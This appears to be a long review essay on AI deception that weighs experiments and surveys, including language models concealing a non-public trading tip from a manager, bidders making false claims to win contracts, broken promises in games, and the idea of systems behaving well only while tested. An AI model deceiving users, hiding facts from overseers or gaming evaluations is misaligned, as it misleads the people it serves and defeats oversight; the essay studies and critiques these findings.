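Shkolnikov ran experiments on two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Their weights are public, so an experimenter can measure the probability a model gives each possible answer before software picks one. The software often picks partly at random, so a model can give an answer other than its most probable one. In one test, the models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. Where the software left the false answer available, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. The false answer was available in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, so how often this happens depends heavily on the settings.

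Later answers can also be poor evidence of earlier lies. When Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE", their later reports of the choice varied widely. The text before the question was identical in every run, so the models could not have made a particular choice that they later remembered or lied about. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models later assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

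In the most relevant experiment, Shkolnikov rebuilt the trading scenario and asked the models whether they had received non-public information before the announcement. The truthful answer was always yes, but Shkolnikov varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, Gemma was 33 percentage points more likely to conceal it, and Qwen was 13 points more likely. Neither the coin-tossing system nor a model that just tends to say no would show this difference.

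This is fairly weak evidence that the models respond to the chance of misleading someone. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. The sentence about the informed manager also repeated that the model had heard of the merger before it was public, which may have partly reminded the model of the right answer. A follow-up experiment designed to isolate the manager's beliefs was inconclusive.

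The results for payoffs were even less clear. Giving Gemma a profit-maximizing role increased its concealment by 12 points when concealment protected profits and by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A model pursuing profit should have concealed less when concealment forfeited profits. But the models often failed questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs, so Shkolnikov does not treat this as a proper test of whether they respond to payoffs.

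Finally, Shkolnikov asked where the strategy came from. Some prompts gave the model a goal of preserving the gains and a reason to conceal the tip. Others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis, which raised the probability of concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models were therefore much less likely to conceal the tip when they had only a motive than when they were also told how to do it. This is mild evidence against the regularity claim for these two models, though both are fairly small by current standards, and Shkolnikov had not registered the analysis in advance.

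Shkolnikov argues that no experiment so far has shown a model to have a deceptive objective of its own, because training or the prompt could always have supplied it. This standard may be impossible to meet, since everything a language model does comes from its training and its input, apart from random choices. Surprisingly, the robots are better evidence by this standard than language models that a misleading strategy can arise from nothing, because they had no examples to copy, though language models are better evidence that an individual agent can adjust what it says to what the receiver knows.

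### Why the choice of definition matters

Applied to the three cases, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Robot's light away from food | Poker bluff | Trading model's false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if a rival follows it and the sender gains | Yes | Yes, if the firm's profits benefit the model |
| Park and colleagues | Only if robots can have beliefs | Yes | Yes, if it is systematic |
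| Chen and colleagues | Only if a sensor reading is a belief | Yes | Yes, if the model stands to gain |
| Fallis and Lewis | Only if the light makes the receiver less accurate and this explains why robots send it | Yes | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Sahbane and colleagues | No | Yes, if its bets depend on opponents' responses | Only if it would report differently when concealment made no difference |

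The broader definitions can count all three cases as deception. In each case a receiver makes a mistake and a sender benefits, but the mechanisms differ. Breeding favored robots whose lamps happened to help them, whereas a language model may work out within a single conversation what its listener doesn't know. A new case is therefore not necessarily further evidence of a single tendency that runs from robots to language models.

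To mislead customers as the regularity claim predicts, the shop's assistant would have to respond to the advantage of misleading them without any training that rewarded it for doing so. The robots didn't have that ability, so they can't provide evidence of it.

Even an agent that meets the intentional definition may do so only because of how it was trained. Sahbane and colleagues found that a sender in their war game learned to deceive when they trained it without restrictions. It learned to be honest when they removed its influence on the receiver during training, or when they rejected every policy that met their definition of deception. In a second game, the sender could earn points only by influencing the receiver, so a sender without influence learned nothing, but rejecting deceptive policies still produced an honest sender. Although the sender's interests conflicted with the receiver's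 in both games, the training method determined whether it deceived. The games were small enough to check every situation, which would be much harder for a language model.

One objection is that this question doesn't matter to the people who are misled. Park and colleagues make this point when they write that philosophical debates should not delay research on deceptive AI or society's response to it. Shkolnikov agrees that functional deception can do harm, and gives the example of old poker computers that cost gamblers money. They are right about harm. A customer who buys the wrong insurance because an assistant misled them loses the same amount whatever happened inside the assistant, and a regulator can reasonably act on that loss alone.

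But to prevent more false answers, the developer needs to know what caused this one. If random selection produced it, the developer can change how the software picks answers. If a grader rewarded false answers, the developer can fix the grader and retrain the model. If the assistant misleads customers only when it expects them not to find out, it will look honest in tests with customers who can check its claims.

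## How do surveys of AI deception use the game results?

In their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues use game results to argue that AI systems have learned to deceive and that this is dangerous. One of their examples is the digital organisms that stopped copying themselves during a speed test, a precedent for the fear that an AI system will behave well only while someone is checking it. Chen and colleagues go further in their 2025 survey, also titled *AI Deception*, and call deception inevitable under certain conditions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that competition will favor AI systems that deceive people. The games are good evidence that AI systems can learn to deceive, but they add little to the arguments about inevitability and competition, which rest mainly on definitions and on comparisons with animals and people.

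### What rests on games in the 2023 survey

Park and colleagues first set out to challenge Meta's claim that CICERO was honest. They later widened the project into a survey of more than a dozen systems, which the journal *Patterns* published in 2024. They start with systems built for a single task, most of them game players such as CICERO, AlphaStar and Pluribus, and then turn to language models. In the best-known case, testers asked GPT-4 to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and GPT-4 told the person it had a vision impairment. The testers had given it hints when it got stuck, but nobody had suggested lying. Park and colleagues then describe the risks of AI deception and propose regulation and research.

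The arguments for most of those risks don't depend on the game results. The argument about fraud is based only on the fact that criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice or write a convincing email. The argument that chatbots will entrench people's false beliefs is based on studies of language models that agree with their users.

Park and colleagues rely more on the game results when they suggest that successors to CICERO might advise politicians and executives, and make politics and business more deceptive. This assumes that deceptive behavior learned in Diplomacy would carry over to advising. None of the game cases tests that assumption, because the researchers evaluated each system on the task it was trained to do.

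Park and colleagues also draw on games in their proposals for regulation. They argue that research on a program that bluffs only at poker needs oversight, even if the program itself seems harmless, because the research can spread deceptive abilities to other products. They think an ethics board might have steered Meta toward a collaborative game.

That advice makes sense only if the choice of training task affects whether a system deceives, and the authors say it does. They find it unsurprising that systems become deceptive in "environments that select for deception". They also attribute the simulated hand's fake grasp to the structure of its training, since the hand was not aware of the person judging it. So although they warn about deception in general, their account of its causes is close to the exploitation claim.

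Some entries in their list don't show a system learning to deceive. One of the studies of Werewolf, a party game in which hidden killers try to avoid being voted out, trained a system to recognize the persuasive techniques that human players used and to predict the outcome. In another entry, researchers adjusted a language model's internal state by hand. One adjustment made it name Mount Everest as the highest mountain even when told to lie, and the opposite adjustment made it claim that the highest mountain was in the United States. This shows that a model can state a falsehood it could have avoided, but the researchers' adjustment caused it to do so.

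### How a speed test became a safety test

The argument about losing control of AI relies most on the digital organisms. Charles Ofria originally used the test to hold copying speed constant while he studied mutation. Park and colleagues call it a safety test, call the organisms AI agents, and say the agents learned to "play dead". They compare the organisms to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which kept emissions low during official tests but otherwise polluted at up to 40 times the legal limit.

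The argument in these surveys is roughly as follows. Drivers slow down when they see a police officer, companies cheat on inspections, and an AI system has already deceived its evaluators. Language models can answer questions about their own abilities and training, and future ones may be able to tell when someone is testing them. If such a model also had a goal its developers didn't intend, it could behave well until release and then pursue that goal.

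The organisms are evidence only that a test has been deceived before, and that happened in a different way, because repeated testing bred organisms that could pass. A language model that is tested once, just before release, has had no chance to adapt to the test in this way. To deceive its evaluators, it would have to work out that it was being tested, which the organisms never did.

The precedent applies better when developers keep retraining a model until it passes the same test. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, of which ten are safe, eight misbehave during the test and two misbehave only outside it. Discarding the eight failures cuts the unsafe share from a half to a sixth, so the test is worth having. But repeating it won't catch the two remaining unsafe versions. This lesson from the organisms holds even if they don't resemble an advanced AI system in any other way.

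The Volkswagen comparison is less helpful because engineers programmed those cars to cheat. The case shows what people will do to pass a test, but it offers little evidence about what a system might learn without being told.

### Is deception inevitable, or is it defined that way?

Chen and colleagues attribute deception to three factors. The *incentive foundation* is any tendency toward deception that a model picked up in training. The model may have copied misleading text, received rewards that failed to capture what its developers wanted, or learned the wrong goal from sound rewards. The *capability precondition* is the ability to understand its situation and people's beliefs, plan ahead, and carry out the plan through persuasion or software tools. The *contextual trigger* is something in the model's surroundings that sets off the deception, such as a lapse in supervision.

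The shop's assistant could have all three. Its training may have rewarded pleasing answers more than accurate ones, it can guess what a customer doesn't know about kettles, and perhaps nobody at the shop reads the conversations. According to the survey's abstract, such a system will inevitably deceive.

Chen and colleagues adapted this scheme from two models of employee fraud. The *fraud triangle* explains fraud by financial pressure, opportunity and rationalization, which is how a person justifies the theft to themselves. The *fraud diamond* adds capability. The adapted scheme has close counterparts to pressure, opportunity and capability, but nothing that clearly corresponds to rationalization. This omission matters because rationalization is the factor that lets the fraud models account for an employee who needs money, could steal it, and refuses. A model trained to be honest might similarly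 not deceive even when it has an incentive, the ability and an opportunity to do so.

Explaining frauds is also different from predicting them. Investigators might find motive, skill and opportunity in all of a hundred frauds. To learn how often these lead to fraud, they would also have to count the employees who had all three and stole nothing. Chen and colleagues write that deception occurs only when all three of their factors are present, which means the factors are necessary. Calling deception inevitable implies that they are also sufficient, and that claim needs different evidence.

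In the section on how the factors combine, the authors cite no study for this stronger claim. They say that once all three are present, deception is the system's best strategy for its learned objective. A small calculation shows why this is close to true by definition. Suppose a model gains G from a successful deception, loses L if caught, gets 0 for honesty, and is caught with probability q. Deceiving is the better strategy when

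(1 − q)G > qL

If G is 10 and L is 90, the model does better by deceiving whenever q is below 0.1. An incentive raises G, capability lowers q, and a trigger such as poor supervision lowers q further. If we count these factors as present only when together they satisfy the inequality, then any system that always picks its best strategy will deceive when they are present. The word "inevitably" leaves open how often the inequality holds and whether language models always pick their best strategy.

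Elsewhere, the survey does cite two works for its claim that a "shadow of intelligence" inevitably emerges as models improve. It later uses one of them as evidence that models are getting better at long tasks. The survey also cites many experiments on individual factors, including some in which models told more falsehoods under pressure. Those experiments show that deception can follow a trigger, but not that it always does. In one of the survey's diagrams, each kind of trigger has only a probability of causing deception. If those probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 and the triggers acted independently, a model facing all three would stay honest about half the time.

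One of the game studies they cite looks like a counterexample. Chen and colleagues describe the hidden-role game of Aitchison and colleagues as a case where deception arises as an optimal strategy. But the red soldier in that game had an incentive and an opportunity to deceive, and it learned to do so only when the researchers added a bonus for deception. A defender could say that the soldier lacked the capability until it learned to deceive, but under that definition of capability, no result could count against the claim. The green soldier, which became deceptive without a bonus, fits the survey's description better.

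The survey also counts some game results as deception with little justification. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program circled through the same three targets to collect points and never finished the course. Chen and colleagues treat the program as a sender and the scoring system as the receiver. But the scoring system accurately recorded which targets the boat had hit, so it is hard to see any error in its record. The program exploited a bad measure without misleading anybody. If such cases count, the number of AI systems classed as deceptive grows quickly, mostly because the definition is broader.

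Chen and colleagues take their functional view of deception partly from Dawkins and Krebs, whose account of animal signals Searcy and Nowicki criticized for not explaining why receivers keep responding. Chen and colleagues do expect people to adapt, and describe a game of cat and mouse between deceptive models and their overseers, but they say the main effect is that models develop better-hidden forms of deception. Their account similarly leaves out the possibility that people stop listening to the models, which would make deception worthless.

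The three factors are still a sensible checklist for developers. The survey recommends better objectives, limits on access to tools, and tests under varied conditions, and it says that models should be able to learn honesty. That advice is hard to reconcile with the caption to its first diagram, which says that nobody can remove deception without damaging a model's core intelligence. The practical parts of the survey make more sense if we read "inevitably" as "more often".

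### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks starts from the general conditions for natural selection, which are variation among individuals, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems could meet all three, because there are many of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy those that sell. Hendrycks adds that evolution tends to produce selfish behavior, even without selfish intentions, and that competition may overwhelm developers' efforts to prevent it.

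Hendrycks argues that deception can help an AI system spread. In one of the paper's examples, some companies tell their AI systems never to break the law, and others tell them not to get caught breaking it. The systems with the weaker rule have more options and tend to outperform the rest. Hendrycks also argues that testing can't remove all deception, because people switch off the systems that misbehave openly and keep those that hide their misbehavior.

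The last point is correct, but the effect may be small. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 900 are well behaved, 80 misbehave openly and 20 hide their misbehavior. Removing the 80 raises the hidden group's share from 2% to only about 2.2%. To become common, the hidden group must also spread faster after release. With a 10% advantage in each generation, it would take about 40 generations to equal the well-behaved group. If customers noticed the harm and switched to other products, the hidden group might never catch up. The argument therefore depends much more on what happens after release than on how systems get past the tests.

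Hendrycks relies mainly on examples from animals and people to argue that selection favors deception. A pit viper looks like a vine to passing birds, and a killdeer pretends to be injured to draw predators away from its nest. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and George H. W. Bush raised taxes after promising not to. Hendrycks also cites a paper in *Proceedings of the Royal Society* for the claim that deception may let cheats exploit those who cooperate conditionally, and uses CICERO as the AI example. These examples show that deception can benefit the deceiver in many settings. In discussing deception, Hendrycks cites no experiment in which signals evolved under controlled incentives and doesn't weigh the evidence that animal signals are mostly reliable.

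The robot experiments would have been more direct evidence, though they only partly fit the argument. Hendrycks thinks that kin selection, which favors help between relatives, would lead AI systems to help one another to the detriment of humans. Floreano and colleagues found helpful signals among related robots, but also among unrelated robots when they bred from whole colonies. Helpful signals evolved when a robot's success depended on how well its neighbors did.

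If a company keeps an AI system only when its customers end up better off, selection favors useful systems, even if they are very unlike humans. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that help an AI system spread. Which trait spreads further depends on whether customers can tell the difference. Hendrycks argues persuasively that selection operates on AI systems and could reward deception, but doesn't show that deceptive systems will usually outcompete honest ones.

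### How the robots changed in retelling

The 2007 robot experiment entered discussions of AI mostly through sources other than the surveys. Park and colleagues don't cite it. Magazines and websites reported it soon after its publication, and researchers still mention it in passing, but the story changed as it was retold.

MIT Technology Review reported that robots that shared genes helped each other, and that when outsiders "were introduced", members of the clan lured them away from the food. The paper describes no test with outsiders. Each colony consisted entirely of clones or entirely of unrelated robots, so related robots never encountered outsiders. The article does include the helpful signals, but it presents an experiment on breeding rules as a story about clan loyalty and hostility to outsiders.

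*80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie* (Abrams 2008), a short item in *Discover*, keeps more of the design and reports that robots in three out of four colonies learned to alert the others, but each "colony" stands for one of the four breeding treatments. It also makes the deception more sinister. Abrams writes that cheats lit up to tell the others that the poison was food, then went to the real food with their lamps off. The original paper reports that robots lit up far from the food, but not that they signaled poison as food. Abrams also describes heroic robots that died while warning others, although poison in the experiment only lowered a robot's score.

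Gizmodo's *Scientists Invent Robots That Lie, Real Bender Closer Than Ever* based its account on *Discover*'s and made it more dramatic. It said the cheats sent their opponents "to their doom", and the writer wondered about arguing with a robot vacuum cleaner. The article still mentioned the three cooperative colonies.

In their 2025 academic paper on persuasion, Li and colleagues summarize the robot study in one sentence, saying that teams of robots misled competitors for food. This nearly reverses the result, because the robots evolved helpful signals when the experimenters selected them as teams.

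| Account | Did helpful signals evolve? | Who misled whom? | What was the misleading signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floreano and colleagues | Yes, in three of four treatments | Unrelated robots misled others in their colony | A light away from the food |
| MIT Technology Review | Yes, among relatives | A clan misled outsiders | A light away from the food |
| Abrams | Yes, in three of four colonies | Cheats misled others in their colony | A light at the poison |
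| Gizmodo | Yes, in three of four colonies | Cheats misled their opponents | A light at the poison |
| Li and colleagues | Not mentioned | Teams misled competitors | Not specified |

The omitted three treatments help explain why the robots evolved misleading signals. A reader told only that robots evolved to deceive won't learn that the signals disappeared when the breeding rule or the makeup of the colonies changed. The early retellings didn't introduce the word "deceptive", which came from the 2007 paper, but by 2025 the follow-up work that corrected it had been out for 16 years.

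The share of treatments that produced honest signals depends on which four the experimenters chose to run, so it would be just as wrong to conclude from the full result that robots are honest three-quarters of the time. If they had run ten versions with unrelated, individually selected robots and one with clones, most of the treatments might have produced misleading signals.

### What a collection of cases can support

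The best defense of the surveys is that their argument doesn't depend on how often AI systems deceive. Park and colleagues treat deception as a dangerous capability, like hacking or acquiring weapons, and one clear case is enough to show that a capability exists and to justify testing for it. Rare deception could still do a lot of harm, since a system that answers a million questions a day and misleads the user in one of every 100,000 answers would do so ten times a day.

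This defense works for the claim that AI systems can deceive, but some of Park and colleagues' proposals need more support. They want regulators to treat every AI system capable of deception as high-risk or unacceptable-risk by default. These are the top two of the four risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, which bans systems at the highest level. Almost any general-purpose language model can write a convincing falsehood, so the rule would cover nearly all of them. To decide which deserve the most attention, a regulator would then need to know how often each one deceives people and how serious the deception is. Claims that deception is "especially likely" in some settings, or inevitable in others, are also about frequency.

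The cases can't show how often AI systems deceive, because they were selected as examples of deception. Nobody has compiled a matching list of systems that could have gained by misleading someone and didn't. Some cases had already been selected once before, such as the story of the digital organisms, which comes from a collection of researchers' most surprising anecdotes. The surveys also aren't independent of each other. Hendrycks co-wrote the 2023 survey and suggested widening its scope. Both works use CICERO and Volkswagen, and repeating a case doesn't add evidence.

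In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Striking individual signs impressed researchers until Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that much of its signing copied its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

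The criticism is aimed mainly at experiments on language models, but it also applies to much of the game evidence. "Playing dead" suggests a plan that the digital organisms didn't have. A few dramatic exchanges made CICERO look like an expert liar, but a later count showed that it broke its commitments about as often as people did. Chen and colleagues do offer a theory, but in a form that is hard to test.

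Park and colleagues had answered part of this criticism two years earlier. They argue that, with so many examples, it is hard to believe each system produced false beliefs by coincidence. They also say that researchers can avoid disputes about an AI system's mind by testing whether its outputs tend to give people true or false beliefs. The first reply is convincing for cases like poker, where the bluffs clearly served the program's training objective, but weaker for CICERO's remark about a girlfriend. The second is a good basis for research, but it requires more than a list of cases. Researchers have to have many players play the same game, vary what they gain by misleading, and count the honest answers as well as the false ones.

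## How do people and language models behave in the same kinds of game?

Economists have long used games to study lying, and researchers now run similar experiments on language models. People and language models already know a language and have some idea of honesty before they play, and the experimenters usually don't train them on the game's payoffs. In the robot experiments, a robot that gained from a false signal was also more likely to be bred. The experiments on people and language models separate the gain from that kind of selection, so they can test the regularity claim in a way the robot experiments couldn't.

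### People often pass up a profitable lie

For his 2005 paper *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, Uri Gneezy ran an experiment that paired players anonymously. The receiver had to choose between options A and B without knowing how much money each would pay the two players. The sender knew the amounts and could tell the receiver that either A or B would earn the receiver more. A receiver who believed the false message would choose the option that paid the sender more.

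| Sender's gain if the lie worked | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | People who chose the selfish option directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

The last column comes from a separate group who chose between the same divisions without sending a message. People lied more when they stood to gain more, and less when the lie would cost the other player more. Most lies would have worked, since 78% of receivers followed the message they got. Even so, only about half of senders lied to gain an extra $10.

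Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik later argued that these figures fit a simple pattern in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome. Dividing the share who lied by the share who chose the selfish option directly gives 55%, 40% and 58%. On this reading, a larger gain produces more lies because more people want the outcome, and it does little to persuade people who object to lying.

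*Preferences for Truth-Telling*, a 2019 meta-study by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combined 90 experiments with more than 44,000 people. In a typical experiment, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns more for a higher one. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but the experimenters know what honest reports would average. At $1 per dot, honest people would earn $3.50 on average, and people who always claimed a six would earn $6. Across the experiments, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, so in this example they would earn a little over $4 on average. Raising the stakes from a few cents to about $50 made little difference. But these lies cost only the experimenter money, so the results may not be a good guide to how people treat a rival.

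Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang tested the Crawford–Sobel model in 2006, with five possible states and several degrees of bias. Senders revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But they consistently revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Average earnings were still close to the prediction.

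People deceive more often when their interests diverge, but many stay honest even when lying would benefit them. The claim that deception regularly emerges when interests diverge is therefore too strong for people, who surely have the ability to deceive and often have the opportunity.

### Lying about a secret choice

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, gave 18 language models a game much like the coin toss between opponents. The model secretly chose A or B and wrote a message to its opponent, who then chose. The model earned 20 points if the choices matched, and the opponent earned 20 if they differed. If the model chose A and said so, a trusting opponent would pick B and win, but if it claimed to have chosen B, the opponent would pick A and lose. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to earn as many points as possible for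 itself and didn't mention deception.

The researchers counted a lie whenever the message named the option that the model hadn't chosen. They ran each version of the game 144 times per model and compared the original with four variations:

| Variation | Why a model might lie less | Models that lied significantly less |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome pays zero | There is nothing to gain | 11 of 18 |
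| The other player chooses before getting the message | The lie comes too late to work | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | The model has a reminder to be honest | 8 of 18 |
| Both players can get their best result together | Their interests largely agree | 4 of 18 |

The variation in timing is the most informative. It changed only the chance that a lie could work and kept the payoffs and the model's instructions the same. The robots couldn't have recognized this difference, but at least some language models can from a change of a few lines in a prompt.

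The last variation supports the regularity claim less well. The claim predicts more deception when interests conflict than when they agree, but only four models showed that difference. One reason may be that models also had grounds for caution in the cooperative game, which offered a high reward if both players chose A and a safe reward for choosing B. In 244 trials a model said A and chose B, while in only 66 it said B and chose A. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models that said A and chose B were protecting themselves in case their partner chose B. Someone forecasting deception from conflicts of interest would have missed those cases.

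The highest rate of lying in the competitive game was about 50%. That matches the equilibrium for players with opposed interests, but a model that picked messages at random would also lie half the time. The evidence that lying was selective therefore comes from differences between versions of the game, but seven models did not lie significantly less even when every payoff was zero.

Models trained to reason step by step before answering lied more in the competitive game than closely related models without that training, and they were more sensitive to whether lying could help. Models that scored higher on two reasoning tests also tended to respond more strongly to the zero-payoff game, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.53. These models are well behind the best current ones, so if the pattern holds, newer models may respond more strongly to such incentives. But the researchers found no consistent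 trend within the Gemma 3 family, whose members differ mainly in size.

### Exaggeration that matches the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game and told each one the state, its bias and its payoff formula. In one prompt they only stated the rules, in another they told the model to maximize its own payoff, and in a third they said that accurate and honest communication was important.

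Theory says that senders should name only a broad range. Instead, the models mostly took the state and added the bias. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.08, for example, a model would say 0.48. To measure how much such messages revealed, the researchers used a statistical receiver that had learned how each model's messages related to the true states, so it could subtract the exaggeration. On their scale, 0 means that the messages reveal nothing and 1 means that they identify the state to within a twentieth of its range:

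| Sender's bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages. Like the people in Cai and Wang's experiment, the other models revealed more than theory predicts.

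The study's title calls such advisers truthful, but a receiver who took 0.48 at face value would choose exactly what the model wanted. The same messages would mislead any receiver who doesn't know the bias, though they are highly informative to one who does. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. This includes messages written under the honesty prompt, so asking for honesty made almost no difference at that bias.

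A more innocent interpretation is that the messages were recommendations about what to choose rather than claims about the state. They were mostly bare numbers, such as "0.48", and the prompt didn't specify which they should be. Requiring the model to finish the sentence "The true state is" would remove the ambiguity.

Inability alone doesn't explain why the models didn't use the theoretical strategy. When the prompt told them how many intervals there should be, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. But the hint made the sender worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. At a bias of 0.12, a sender that reveals the state loses 0.0144 on average, while one that names the correct interval loses 0.0496. The models had no good reason to be vague with a receiver that could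 undo their exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit the sender.

### Breaking promises they didn't make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine language models broke their public promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The models played six games with three to five players. In one, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players split it equally. A player gets back at most half of each token it puts in, so it earns the most by keeping all five.

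The researchers told each model to maximize its payoff, listed what it and the other players had announced, and asked for its real move. The prompt didn't specify whether the model had to keep its word. The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write them, so that every model would face the same situations. They counted any move that differed from the model's assigned announcement as a lie.

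This makes the main figure hard to interpret. In the token game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their promises 83% of the time at every group size. A player that always keeps its tokens would have the same rate, because five of the six possible announcements name another number. In a game with two options, a player that always makes the same choice will contradict half of its announcements, and many of the rates in those games are exactly 50%. The simplest explanation is that these models worked out the best move and ignored the announcement.

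The models' explanations of their moves are consistent with this. A grading model scored 20,428 explanations for awareness of breaking a promise, and for most models, the majority showed little or no awareness. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of this behavior is unreflective pursuit of payoffs. The behavior isn't good evidence of deception, because the models didn't choose the signals and no receiver acted on them, but it is a useful warning for anyone who plans to rely on an AI agent's commitments.

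The researchers suggest that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one of its own. A similar game in which models wrote their own messages gives some reason to doubt this. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. A contributed token returned only 0.32 to its contributor, and the prompt told each model to maximize its own earnings. This study counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than five tokens or a quarter of the stated amount. Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises, about ten times the rate of any other model.

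Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was tested in both studies, went against 42% to 49% of its assigned announcements in the one-round token game, but broke at most 2% of its own promises when Seyedin and colleagues tested different punishment rules. These rates aren't directly comparable, because repeated rounds and a manager who could fine players both gave the model reasons to keep its promises. Still, how often a model goes against announcements it didn't write seems to be a poor predictor of how often it breaks its own promises.

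### Threats and sales pitches

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) explicitly studies emergent deception. In its experiment, 20 copies of GPT-5-mini managed rival industries and armies that drew on a shared natural resource. Each agent could attack one neighbor per turn and tell its neighbors whom it planned to attack next, if anyone. The researchers counted a declaration as a lie when the agent's next move didn't match it. The lie rate was 44% when the prompt didn't give permission to lie and 65% when it did.

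Most of these lies were empty threats or attacks on a different neighbor from the one named. Permission to lie doubled the share of declarations followed by an attack on someone else, from 17% to 34%. Only 0.4% to 2% of declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack. That may be partly because agents seldom promised peace, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable their promises were.

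The 44% figure probably includes honest changes of plan. By the time an agent could carry out a threat, its target might have built a larger army or lost the industry worth stealing. CICERO's constant replanning created the same problem. The 21-percentage-point increase is better evidence of deliberate misdirection, since changing circumstances don't obviously explain it. But permission to lie doesn't change the payoffs, so the increase shows the effect of wording.

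In *Evolving Deception*, six language models competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder received a private description of its real abilities, costs and timelines, and its only goal was to win the contract. GPT-4o played both the client, who couldn't see those descriptions, and an auditor, who could see them and counted false claims.

Even when the prompt said nothing about deception, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim, depending on the model. After each bidder reviewed a session and rewrote its own instructions, the range rose to 90% to 98%. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

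The paper presents this as deception emerging as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. A single rewrite can't show that, because there was no population in which honest and deceptive bidders spread at different rates, and the bidders already made false claims in most sessions before revising anything.

The higher win rate doesn't show that more deception helped, either. Bidders whose reflection aimed at honesty also won often, and Gemini won every contract that way. The rewrite may have improved their sales pitches in general. But even these bidders made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Two of the models, Gemini and Kimi, made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders without such guidance. Either the guidance failed or the auditor was counting something other than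 dishonesty.

The paper's other main argument is that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations. Qwen revised its instructions for one scenario and then played nine new ones. It won all nine with a deceptive strategy and 67% with an honest one. If each scenario counted once, the difference is nine wins versus six, which is weak support for a general law.

Still, the bidding experiment is the closest of these studies to the shop's assistant. The bidders had a commercial goal, a customer who couldn't check their claims, and no instruction to lie. They made false claims in most sessions. Unlike the robot results, this is a reason to expect such claims from a language model, at least for these models and prompts.

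### Payoffs, models and prompts

These studies differ too much for us to average their lie rates:

| Study | Models | Incentive | Wording about deception | What counted as a lie | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Bergen | 18 | Points for winning a two-player game | None, or a reminder that lying is wrong | Naming the option not chosen | 11 models lied less when nothing was at stake |
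| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | 8 | A receiver's choice slightly above the truth | None, or a request for honesty | No direct count; they measured information revealed | Far more information than theory predicts, with the bias added |
| Shi and colleagues | 9 | Payoffs in six group games | None | A move that differed from an assigned announcement | 56.6% on average |
| Seyedin and colleagues | 6 | Tokens kept or shared | None | A contribution well off the model's own promise | 13.3% for Qwen, far less for the others |
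| Bhandary and colleagues | 1 | Survival and conquest | None, or permission to lie | An attack that didn't match the declaration | 44%, or 65% with permission |
| *Evolving Deception* | 6 | Winning a contract | None, or permission to deceive | Any false claim in a session | 84% to 94% without permission, before revision |

Only the first two studies changed the incentive to send a misleading message while keeping the rest of the game nearly the same. In the two-player game, many models lied less when lying couldn't help them. In the Crawford–Sobel game, models exaggerated more as the bias grew. Gneezy tested whether people lie more often when the prize is bigger, but neither study tested this with models.

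Shi and colleagues' results roughly parallel Gneezy's finding about harm. Models broke their announcements in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain by doing so without hurting the group, but in only 38.4% of the cases where they would gain at the group's expense. But the two kinds of cases mostly arose in different games, so differences between the games could explain the gap.

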